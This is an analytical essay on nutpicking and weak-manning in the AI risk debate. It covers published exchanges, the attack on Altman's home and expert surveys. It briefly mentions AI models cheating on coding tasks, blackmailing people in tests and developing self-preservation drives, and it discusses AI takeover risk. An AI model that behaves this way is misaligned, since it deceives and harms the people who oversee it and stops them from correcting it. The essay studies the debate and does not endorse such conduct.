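If a thorough critic's success in finding a bad argument is weak evidence against a side, failure to find one must be strong evidence for it. In the last column of the table, the reader's confidence that the case is good rises from 50% to 85% after the critic checks three arguments and finds nothing wrong. If the critic checks 20 and finds nothing, the reader should be almost certain that the case is good, since a poor case would survive such a search about once in a million attempts.

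The two effects have to balance when each is weighted by its probability. Before the critic begins, the reader should expect about a 94% chance of a report of a bad argument, which would lower the reader's confidence by three points, and a 6% chance of the surprising outcome, which would raise it by almost 50. If both outcomes lowered the reader's confidence, the reader should have been less confident from the start.

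Readers rarely learn that a critic's search failed, because a critic who finds nothing usually publishes nothing. More often, a determined critic publishes something weak. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* ends with the remark that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. One commenter objected that creationists' poor arguments do not confirm evolution. But those arguments do give it some support if creationists would have produced better ones had any existed, though far less than the theory's successful predictions do.

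Kevin Drum's view that nutpicking almost refutes itself relies on the same reasoning. In *Kevin's Law*, the blogger Matthew Yglesias quotes Drum's maxim that a critic "forced to rely on random blog commenters" has "pretty much made exactly the opposite point". The word "forced" matters because a critic would rather quote a senator than an anonymous commenter, so quoting the commenter suggests that no senator had said anything suitable.

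Quoting only a commenter is good evidence that a movement is sensible only if the critic first checked its prominent members. Suppose there are 20 of them, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of having said something wild if the movement is sensible and a 0.5 chance if it is not. The probability that none of them did is then 0.122 if the movement is sensible and about one in a million if it is not, so a reader who knows that the critic checked all 20 before turning to commenters should be almost certain that the movement is sensible. If there is instead an even chance that the critic never looked beyond the comments, the probability of seeing only a commenter quoted is 0.5 × 0.122 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.561 if the movement is sensible and almost exactly 0.5 if it is not. A reader who started at 50% should then rise to just 53%.

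Drum also called nutpicking lazy in Washington Monthly, which weakens his maxim. The lazier the critic, the less a bad example suggests that no better one exists. Someone who went straight to the comments because they were easy to search has revealed very little about the movement. The maxim is strongest against a well-read opponent who has followed the movement for years and would have known of a better example.

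### When a weak example carries weight

A hand-picked example can still seriously weaken a case if other arguments share its fault. Tom's pigeons show that a cleverer species does not always destroy a duller one, but Mara's main argument, that developers cannot check what goals a system has acquired, does not assume otherwise. If Tom had instead shown that developers can check a system's goals, he would have refuted her main argument and every other argument that relies on the same premise. When twenty arguments must all be right or all be wrong, a critic who reads all twenty has no more chances to find a fault than one who reads a single argument. The reader's probability should then fall at least as far as 17%, and further if the side has no other arguments.

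An example also counts for more if the side chose it. When a side names a book or essay as its best, the critic is no longer picking from the pool. If the side chose that text without knowing which of its arguments were sound, a fault in the text's central argument would count as much as a fault in a random one, which again means 17%. If the side can tell its good arguments from its bad ones, the fault counts for more, because the arguments it passed over are probably weaker still. Yglesias makes a similar exception for group blogs. He thinks a post that the people in charge have promoted to the front page is fair game, but a diary section that anyone can write in is like a comment thread. A long book is itself a pool, however, so one silly sentence found by combing through 300 pages is very weak evidence against the side.

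It can also matter who endorses a bad argument. Mara's colleagues know the subject and have good reason to discard arguments that would embarrass them. If most of them endorse the species argument, that is evidence about their judgement, and so about the other arguments they vouch for. One colleague's endorsement is much weaker evidence, because Tom may have asked 50 people before he found that colleague. To show that a side's informed members accept an argument, a critic needs a survey or something close to one.

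### Limits of the calculation

The figures of 0.9 and 0.5 are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If each argument in a good case were 99% likely to be sound, a reader's confidence that the case is good should fall to 15%, not 47%, when a critic searches 20 arguments and reports a bad one. The 99% figure might be realistic for a mathematics paper, where one invalid step is alarming however hard the referee looked for it. A public movement with thousands of members will make plenty of bad arguments even if it is right, so 0.9 seems closer for a movement.

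Arguments are also rarely independent, because people on the same side read each other, share premises and repeat each other's mistakes. The effective pool is therefore smaller than the number of arguments, so a bad example should move a reader more. A search that finds no bad example is also weaker evidence that the side's arguments are sound, because checking 20 versions of one sound argument is not much better than checking it once.

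Readers rarely know the size of the pool. Someone who thinks it equally likely that Tom chose from three arguments or from 20 should end at 38%. This is a little above the midpoint of 24% and 47%, because finding a bad argument is evidence that the pool was large. Rappoport (2025) shows more generally, in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, that a receiver who expects the sender to hold more evidence should respond less favourably to whatever the sender reports. Readers of a hostile critic should therefore discount bad examples more heavily when the critic probably had many arguments to choose from. Farina and colleagues also found that their theory's main predictions held in a simple version where the receiver does not know how many balls the sender had.

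Critics also differ in skill. Suppose one notices only half of the unsound arguments they read. If this critic searches 20 arguments and reports a bad one, the reader's confidence in the side should fall to 39%, about as far as if a critic who notices every unsound argument had searched ten. If the critic finds nothing, the reader's confidence should rise to 99%, but the likelihood ratio in the side's favour is only 113, down from about 127,000 with the critic who notices everything. A critic who mistakes sound arguments for unsound ones is a bigger problem, because a reader who can't check the example can't tell whether anything is wrong with it. Critics may also fail on purpose. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that someone secretly working for the other side could argue badly without lying.

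Real arguments vary in how flawed they are. If a hostile critic searches a large pool for the worst argument and finds one that is only slightly flawed, the reader learns a lot about the others, which are probably no worse. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the best results selected from a large sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. A bigger pool therefore does not always make a selected example less informative. It does in the worked example because the critic reports only that an argument is unsound, not how bad it is.

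## Published exchanges: whom each side chooses to answer

Most recorded cases of weak-manning come from public complaints, usually by someone on the side that feels misrepresented. Readers can use these cases to check whom a critic answered, whether the critic quoted that person accurately, and whether that person's side had a better argument available. The cases can't show how often either side weak-mans the other, or which side does it more. If each side did it 100 times in a year, but the concerned complained about 20 cases and the sceptics about two, the sceptics would appear to do it ten times as often. The real record may be skewed in the same direction, because many of the concerned write on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argue at length about how other people argue.

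Some critics accuse the other side of misstating an argument rather than choosing a weak one to answer. In 2024 Malcolm Murray accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of using straw men against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Readers can test that charge by comparing the firm's statements with the text of the bill. To test a charge of weak-manning, they also have to know the other side's better arguments.

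### Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk urging people to doubt the assumptions behind work on AI risk, and to doubt its extreme-sounding conclusions even more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which lists 22 of his arguments. Half of these are about whether the idea of AI risk is correct, and the rest are about its effects on people who believe it, such as making them grandiose or drawing them into something like a religion.

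One of Cegłowski's objections was that the case for AI risk relies on vague definitions. An argument can seem to prove that A leads to C through B while using B in two senses. For example, "intelligent" might mean good at solving puzzles in one step and good at getting one's own way in the next. MIRI's reply grants that this is true of "a lot of low-grade futurism", but says its author knows of no case in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the mistake. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was then the best-known statement of the concerned side's case. Cegłowski needed to cite a passage from it if his objection was meant to include Bostrom; if he meant only popular futurists, he was right about them but had left the stronger source unanswered.

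Readers can check MIRI's denial, since a single passage from Bostrom would refute it. The concession is harder to check because it names no futurists, so readers cannot tell how common the bad argument was or whether the people making it had any connection with MIRI.

MIRI's reply paraphrases and answers all 22 of Cegłowski's points rather than picking out the weakest, and it includes some that sound like jokes. Cegłowski cited the Australian army's failure to massacre emus in the 1930s as a reason to doubt that superior intelligence wins conflicts. MIRI answered that repeated encounters favour the smarter side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The reply also makes concessions to better arguments. Cegłowski asked how people who cannot build a secure webcam could expect to program a perfect morality into a machine at the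 first attempt. MIRI agreed that they should not try, and said that researchers should look for designs that tolerate mistakes.

One of his stronger arguments has become weaker with time. He said that the AI of the time was made of fairly simple mathematical objects trained on a lot of data, which did not seem likely to lead to machines that improve themselves. MIRI allowed that this might be true. By November 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) was reporting that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model. A critic who answered only this argument today would be picking a weak one, though in 2017 it was among the best available.

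Cegłowski's arguments about believers come closer to nutpicking, because they judge an idea by the people it attracts. MIRI accepted that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but held that this evidence loses most of its weight once somebody has heard the arguments. Two people may look equally like cranks even if one has good reasons for expecting human-level AI this century and the other has none for expecting UFOs to land in Greenland.

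MIRI added that appearances were good anyway, and listed ten researchers as examples, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, then of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton. The list refutes the claim that only cranks worry about AI. But MIRI chose the names because they helped its case, so the list is weak evidence of what most researchers thought.

### Mechanize and the missing standard text

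Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom. Their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* mostly treats the book fairly. It quotes several long passages and disputes the book's main claims. One is that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Another is that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe.

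Barnett and colleagues also list all six lines of evidence that the book's online appendix gives for alien motives in AI, among them models that cheated on coding tasks, blackmailed people in tests or praised Hitler. They reply that these are human vices and so point to human-like motives. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures whose tastes nobody could have predicted. They answer that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. In response to the book's claim that people will get only a single try, they argue that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, which will give people time to notice and correct faults.

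The essay emphasizes the book's parables, and its complaints about them are fair because Yudkowsky and Soares chose to make their case that way. Some of the longest parables are in the chapter that presents the main argument for misalignment, including an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, so the criticism does not depend on quoting the book's silliest pages.

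A forum member reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, and readers disputed the choice of target. Tristan Katz, who found the general case for AI doom fairly convincing, thought that the book had presented it poorly and that alien preferences were a red herring. Katz argued that if one human became superintelligent, the result could be disastrous just because that person wanted different things from everyone else. Katz wanted the critics to read several texts and answer the best version of the case they could find, which is normal practice in academia.

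Yarrow Bouchard defended the choice on the grounds that the book was the latest statement of the argument, its authors had taken great care over it, and some reviewers had complained that it differed too little from their earlier work. When Bouchard asked which version was better, Katz pointed to Bostrom's book and Rob Miles's videos, but admitted to not knowing the field well enough to name the best one. Katz and some friends had read the book, found flaws in it, and repaired the argument themselves. Bouchard thought this went beyond steelmanning, because Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the repaired argument. Katz was asking Mechanize to answer what Aikin and Casey call an iron man.

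Katz had a point about scope. The essay opens by promising to engage with critics who say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world, and many of those critics do not rely on Yudkowsky and Soares. Bouchard conceded that refuting the book would not refute the AI safety community's views as a whole. However, the essay's conclusion is about Yudkowsky and Soares's own thesis, and it does not explicitly claim to refute those wider views. If the essay's arguments are right, they give readers a reason to reject near-certain extinction, but not Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

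Some readers answered the essay's own arguments. One pointed out that training affects a network only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update method, both of which would easily fit into DNA, so the contrast with evolution was much weaker than Mechanize claimed. On LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduced the essay with objections placed at the relevant points, so readers can see which passages drew none.

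Much of the forum discussion was about money. Nick Laing found it hard to read the essay in good faith because the people who wrote it run Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work. Bouchard replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, so the same suspicion applied to both sides. Yudkowsky explained that a donor had separately given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. A week into the discussion, Bouchard regretted that only one comment had dealt with the substance of the essay. Mechanize had chosen to answer a strong opponent, but few of those readers engaged with its arguments.

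### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, and federal officials said he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July, so the case had not yet come to trial.

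Within two days of the attack on Sam Altman's residence, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite". Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026). He called the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology and described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and disputed Tan's account in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026).

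| | Tan | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | The suspect was a "PauseAI member". | He joined a public Discord chat server about two years earlier, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. |
| **Position** | He held six "community roles". | He had no role in the organisation. |
| **Messages** | In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". | He posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. |
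| **Deletions** | PauseAI deleted his messages after the attack. | A moderator began deleting them as part of a routine ban, and stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. On Discord, a "role" can be just a label on a user's account, so a person could have six without holding any position in the organisation. But most of Tan's readers probably pictured an organiser. Tan also wrote that moderators had once deleted another user's warning about violent language on the server, and PauseAI's statement does not address this.

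Presenting this man as the product of a whole movement is nutpicking unless people like him are common in it, and any large public chat server is likely to include a few alarming people. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post responding to the attack, calls it the first violent incident in the name of AI safety that its author knew of. Tan offered two other examples. One was a former member of the protest group Stop AI, who had allegedly expressed an intention to harm OpenAI's staff in 2025. The other was a shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home, where somebody left a note reading "No data centers". Police had not named a suspect or a motive, and people oppose data centres over noise and electricity bills as well as extinction risk. Tan had no evidence that the gunman shared the ideology Tan was describing.

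Tan's essay is stronger when it turns to the movement's leaders. Yudkowsky did write in TIME in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions is that everyone on Earth will die. Quoting him is not nutpicking, because he is one of the most prominent people concerned about AI risk. Tan also says that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban that governments would enforce, with airstrikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. Tan does not mention the ban. Many people would find this proposal alarming too, but it is very different from encouraging a private citizen to throw firebombs.

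Tan also describes an "unspoken agreement" in the community that the attacker's real fault was bad timing. He attributes this view to no one, which makes it a hollow man, and several people had said the opposite. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. Stop AI said it did not condone any violence, according to Common Dreams.

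Even if violent people are rare in the movement, talk of extinction might push a few listeners towards violence. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told reporters that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepted that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme acts, and said that preventing radicalisation needed continuous effort. One attack cannot show how large this effect is. Measuring it would require comparing the movement's rate of violence with the rate in other movements of a similar size that also believe lives are at stake. The comparison would also have to allow for other people who have said similar things about AI, including AI executives, who have often warned of disaster, as users of X pointed out to Krishnan.

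*You can't trust violence* complains of a double standard. Its author had occasionally heard that anyone who truly believed AI could kill everybody would be bombing AI companies, and now heard others blame people who warn about AI for somebody else's violence. Different critics may have made the two remarks. But anyone who makes both treats peaceful conduct as a sign of insincerity and violence as a sign of what the movement is really like, so nothing its members do could count in their favour.

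### The concerned writing the sceptics' case

People concerned about AI risk sometimes write the sceptical case themselves instead of answering a particular sceptic. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, did this in 2019 in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*. He wanted to explain why so few of his colleagues took the subject seriously. Researchers cannot examine every cause strangers bring them, so they use rules of thumb to decide which arguments deserve their time. Krueger thought the case for AI risk failed many rules that usually work well, and that its supporters could look much like flat-earthers at first glance.

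Krueger listed eight such rules from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the subject. One was that the only people raising the alarm are non-experts, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and "the talkative crazy guy next to you on the bus". A busy listener who follows this rule is nutpicking, because they judge everyone worried about AI by the loudest of them. After the list, Krueger noted that many of these reactions rest on serious misunderstandings.

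Krueger was describing uninformed sceptics, so he had no particular opponent to misquote. He did not weak-man the sceptics either, because he was explaining why an uninformed researcher might reasonably ignore the subject and never suggested that informed sceptics had no better arguments. However, a reader who knows no other sceptical text may assume that these rules are the sceptics' whole case.

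Some of the rules were stronger than first reactions. On the Alignment Forum, one reader of *A list of good heuristics* who already knew the arguments for AI risk still found six of them compelling:

- People who predict doom from technology have usually been wrong.
- Nobody has described a concrete way in which the disaster would happen.
- The claim is not empirically testable.
- The claim is too extreme.
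- It does not fit the reader's experience of existing AI systems.
- The danger is too far off for useful work now.

The last two have lost much of their force since 2019 as AI has become more capable. Mechanize's essay later developed the complaint about testing at length, so serious sceptics do make at least that argument.

Another reader objected that Krueger had announced in the title of *A list of good heuristics* that the case for AI risk fails, stated each rule as a fact, and left the warning about misunderstandings until the end. This reader suggested moving the warning to the top and beginning the entries with phrases such as "some people may believe". One entry, that Hollywood and not AI researchers had invented the worry, was also false. The mathematician I. J. Good was already asking in 1959 whether an intelligence explosion would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human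 race.

This reader was afraid that the list would mislead people into scepticism, but it could also be unfair to sceptics. A sceptic writing the same list would probably have left out the claim about Hollywood because it is so easy to refute. Krueger had no reason to leave it out, since he was recording what people believed on first hearing about AI risk rather than the arguments sceptics would most like to defend.

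*I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department* describes an autumn 2023 course that combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology. In the comments, people argued about whether criticisms such as LeCun's were worth teaching. One participant thought them unreasonable but representative of the sceptics, since LeCun is an influential expert and nobody could call him cherry-picked.

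The same participant cited the scientist Michael Nielsen, who had looked for a sceptical work as deep as the best texts by people worried about AI risk and was surprised to find none. Nielsen recommended three shorter pieces instead, which were LeCun and Zador's article, Krueger's list, and an essay by Katja Grace, who researches AI risk. The participant complained that LeCun was the only harsh critic in the group and the others were more or less AI safety people playing devil's advocate.

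An argument from someone close to the field can still be strong. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument for catastrophe step by step, with the reasons for believing each step, before listing the gaps in it. The first step is the claim that superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, partly because such systems would be worth a lot of money. Grace's opponents can recognise their own case in this outline, which they cannot do in most hostile summaries.

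People close to the field tend to argue about whether the case for extinction risk is sound. They are less likely to complain, as Marcetic and Korman do, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Students who read only Grace and Krueger might conclude that every sceptic is arguing about the same thing. Adding LeCun to the reading list would not correct that impression, since he also argues mainly about whether machines would want to take over.

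### The dispute over Anthropic and free will

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will".

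Mills describes the view in several ways that are not equivalent. The article first calls it "a common view inside Anthropic". Further down, it describes a consensus "among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. One version of the headline calls it Anthropic's "vision", and the article says some people see it as Amodei's own worldview. What people would hand over also varies, from "some decision-making power" in the opening sentence to "free will" in another headline. The article attributes the fear of losing free will to critics, who describe a slippery slope.

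The claim about employees would be nutpicking if only a few of them held the view and Axios had presented them as typical. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees held the view or had discussed it. "A consensus among some employees" would be literally true even if only 20 people in a company of thousands agreed with each other, but "common" would then be misleading. Axios was right to call the view common if half the company shares it, even if the chief executive rejects it. Amodei's denial does not show how many employees held the view, because it was about his own opinion.

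An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would help if it separated predictions from wishes. Dean Ball, a senior strategist at OpenAI, told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people do not always think it is good. Someone who expects humans to lose control and dreads it could easily be counted with someone who looks forward to it. Ball works for one of Anthropic's main competitors, though his remark was about AI safety circles in general.

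Axios also mentioned a slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and had come to light in a lawsuit. The slide is very weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe today, because a company produces many slides over several years and a lawsuit lets hostile lawyers search them for the most embarrassing one.

The claim about Amodei is different because an account of one man's opinion can be a straw man but not nutpicking. Mills quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks. Amodei had told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distributed resources, perhaps according to values derived from human ones.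 Mills also included evidence on the other side by reporting Amodei's statement that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered that AI should not govern society but may reasonably do particular jobs. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills's follow-up, reports that he thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software. He wrote that nobody who had read him carefully could reasonably think otherwise, in a passage that also appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The Straits Times noted that he did not address the earlier remarks.

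On this evidence, Mills was right that Amodei favours handing over some decisions, and Amodei was right that he had never proposed surrendering free will. The headlines blurred the difference. But Amodei's distinction does not settle every case. A driverless car does a job, while an AI that distributes a society's resources comes close to governing it, even if it follows human values. Amodei described that economy as one possible future and did not recommend it, so the passage does not contradict his denial, though it does make the question reasonable to ask him.

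Amodei's rivals had opposed the idea without naming anyone who held it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Until Axios named Anthropic, readers could not tell whether they were answering a real opponent or a hollow man. Amodei then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. If any of these executives has a serious argument for keeping humans in charge, quoting only their slogans weak-mans them.

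### Who counts as fringe

The two sides disagree about who counts as fringe, and therefore about which replies are nutpicking. In its statement on the Altman attack, PauseAI insisted that concern about advanced AI "is not a fringe position". Tan called it an ideology that money and newspapers had moved from the fringe to the centre. People use "fringe" for a view that few people hold, one whose supporters have no standing in their field, or one they consider absurd. A critic can switch between these meanings without noticing.

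Serious concern about AI is no longer fringe, if "fringe" refers to the standing of the people who hold it. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Hubinger leads alignment science at one of the world's foremost AI companies. A critic who quotes any of these three is quoting a leading specialist, and sceptics are wrong to dismiss all such fears as the work of cranks.

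Their claims differed, though. Christiano spoke of takeover, which need not kill everyone, and gave no percentage. Hinton described an unsolved problem. Hubinger gave a figure for extinction but also judged the risk from current models to be low. Reporting that "leading experts expect AI to kill us all" exaggerates what each of them said.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% or more. He has published on AI safety for years, so he does not lack credentials, but his estimate is an outlier even among people concerned about AI risk. Expressed as odds, Hubinger's minimum of 10% is one to nine, Kokotajlo's 80% is four to one, and 99% is 99 to one. Yampolskiy's odds are therefore about 25 times those of Kokotajlo, who is already among the most pessimistic of the well-known forecasters. Someone who accepts Hubinger's minimum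 could think that the companies should continue under strict conditions, whereas someone who accepts 99% can hardly support building the systems at all.

A critic who presents 99% as what people worried about AI risk believe is therefore nutpicking, even though the figure comes from a professor. Tan does something similar in an essay, writing that estimates "climbed from 50% to 90% to 99.99999%" without saying whose they were. Unless the same people kept raising their estimates, the three numbers show only that people disagree, and putting the highest last makes it look like the view the movement is heading toward.

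People worried about AI risk can make the opposite mistake by choosing only respectable names. PauseAI's statement cites Stuart Russell for the claim that concern about AI is the consensus among the field's foremost experts. LeCun, who is as eminent as Hinton, says he has no concerns about extinction, so any consensus has at least one prominent exception. Naming Christiano, Hinton and Hubinger proves that some distinguished people are worried, and naming LeCun proves that one is not, but hand-picked names don't show what experts typically think.

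One person who commented on Krueger's list in 2019 had run into this problem. Three years earlier, they had helped compile a list of worried researchers, partly because an older list included Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher who in their view regarded such worries as prejudice in favour of carbon-based life. By 2019 they no longer thought it very useful to count who was worried. They suggested setting out the specific views and reasons of prominent researchers on both sides, including those who think the subject silly, and letting readers judge which group reasons better.

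## Surveys and forecasting studies: what each side believes

Surveys show how many people accept an argument or share an estimate, so they can settle some accusations that lists of eminent names cannot. Most cover AI researchers and forecasters, though, and reveal little about the columnists and bloggers who do much of the arguing. In a few studies, committed people from both sides argued with each other for weeks or months. These studies give some idea of how much disagreement would remain if nobody relied on hostile summaries.

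### The off-switch argument

A critic looking for an easy target among the sceptics' arguments could choose the claim that people will always be able to switch off a dangerous AI, but Field (2025) found in a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, that this claim is far from rare. Field invited 1,090 people to take the survey, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. To prepare it, Field used a language model to extract objections and counterarguments from transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts had reacted to the standard case for existential risk. Field then turned the nine leading ones into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

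The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each profession. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
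| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
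| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The sixth statement read in full, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". This is a strong claim, yet 35% of these experts accepted it. Academics averaged 2.93, just below the midpoint, so as a group they were divided. Safety researchers rejected it almost unanimously. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If so, their ratings of the off-switch statement added up to nine, and none of them can have agreed with it, because even one rating of 4 and six of 1 would total ten.

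A critic who rebuts the off-switch argument is therefore answering a view many AI experts hold, though not necessarily the sceptics' best argument. Field's figures don't show how many sceptics use it. Of all respondents, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, and at most 81% of that group could have trusted the off switch. The true share is probably lower than that but higher than the 35% among all respondents, since people who agreed with one of the two statements tended to agree with the other.

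The survey also bears on the argument that LeCun attributes to Hinton, that intelligent machines will want to take over. About half of the respondents agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI. The word "spontaneously" makes this result ambiguous, because respondents could agree either because they expect machines to have something like an animal's instincts, which is the idea LeCun attacks, or because they accept the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. The survey cannot separate these groups, but it does show that LeCun's target somewhat resembles a common expert opinion.

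Field describes two clusters of views. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can turn it off, and the risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry. The answers in each cluster tend to go together, but often only loosely. Field's diagram includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Many people also combine views from both clusters, so an engineer who calls AI a tool may still doubt that people can turn it off. If the same people rated every statement, at least 20% of them thought both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

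At least 37% of Field's respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, a figure that is wrongly given in the abstract as 21%. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. A table puts 63% in the category of people who had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. An unknown number of the 63% had also heard the name. It would be fair to say that most of these experts knew little or nothing about one of the main arguments for AI risk, but not that four in five had never heard of it.

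Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Field also had each participant read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and then rate the statements again. Opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

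The sample has serious limits. Only about one in ten people responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, although at the bottom of that range a quarter of AI experts would still trust the off switch.

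### How high people put the risk

Larger surveys have asked for probabilities instead of reasons, and are useful for checking claims about who is fringe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

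Yampolskiy's 99% and Kokotajlo's 80% therefore lie well outside the range that covers nearly all of these researchers, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% falls within it. Field notes that roughly 40% of the researchers in this survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, although Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and the survey question had no deadline. At least one researcher in 20 answered 0%. A critic can find a qualified person to quote for almost any number, and can also choose between two accurate averages. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so a writer who wants researchers to sound worried will prefer the mean.

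People who ask a chatbot about AI risk will get a misleading impression of agreement. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. That average hides the disagreement among researchers, some of whom answered 0% and others 70%.

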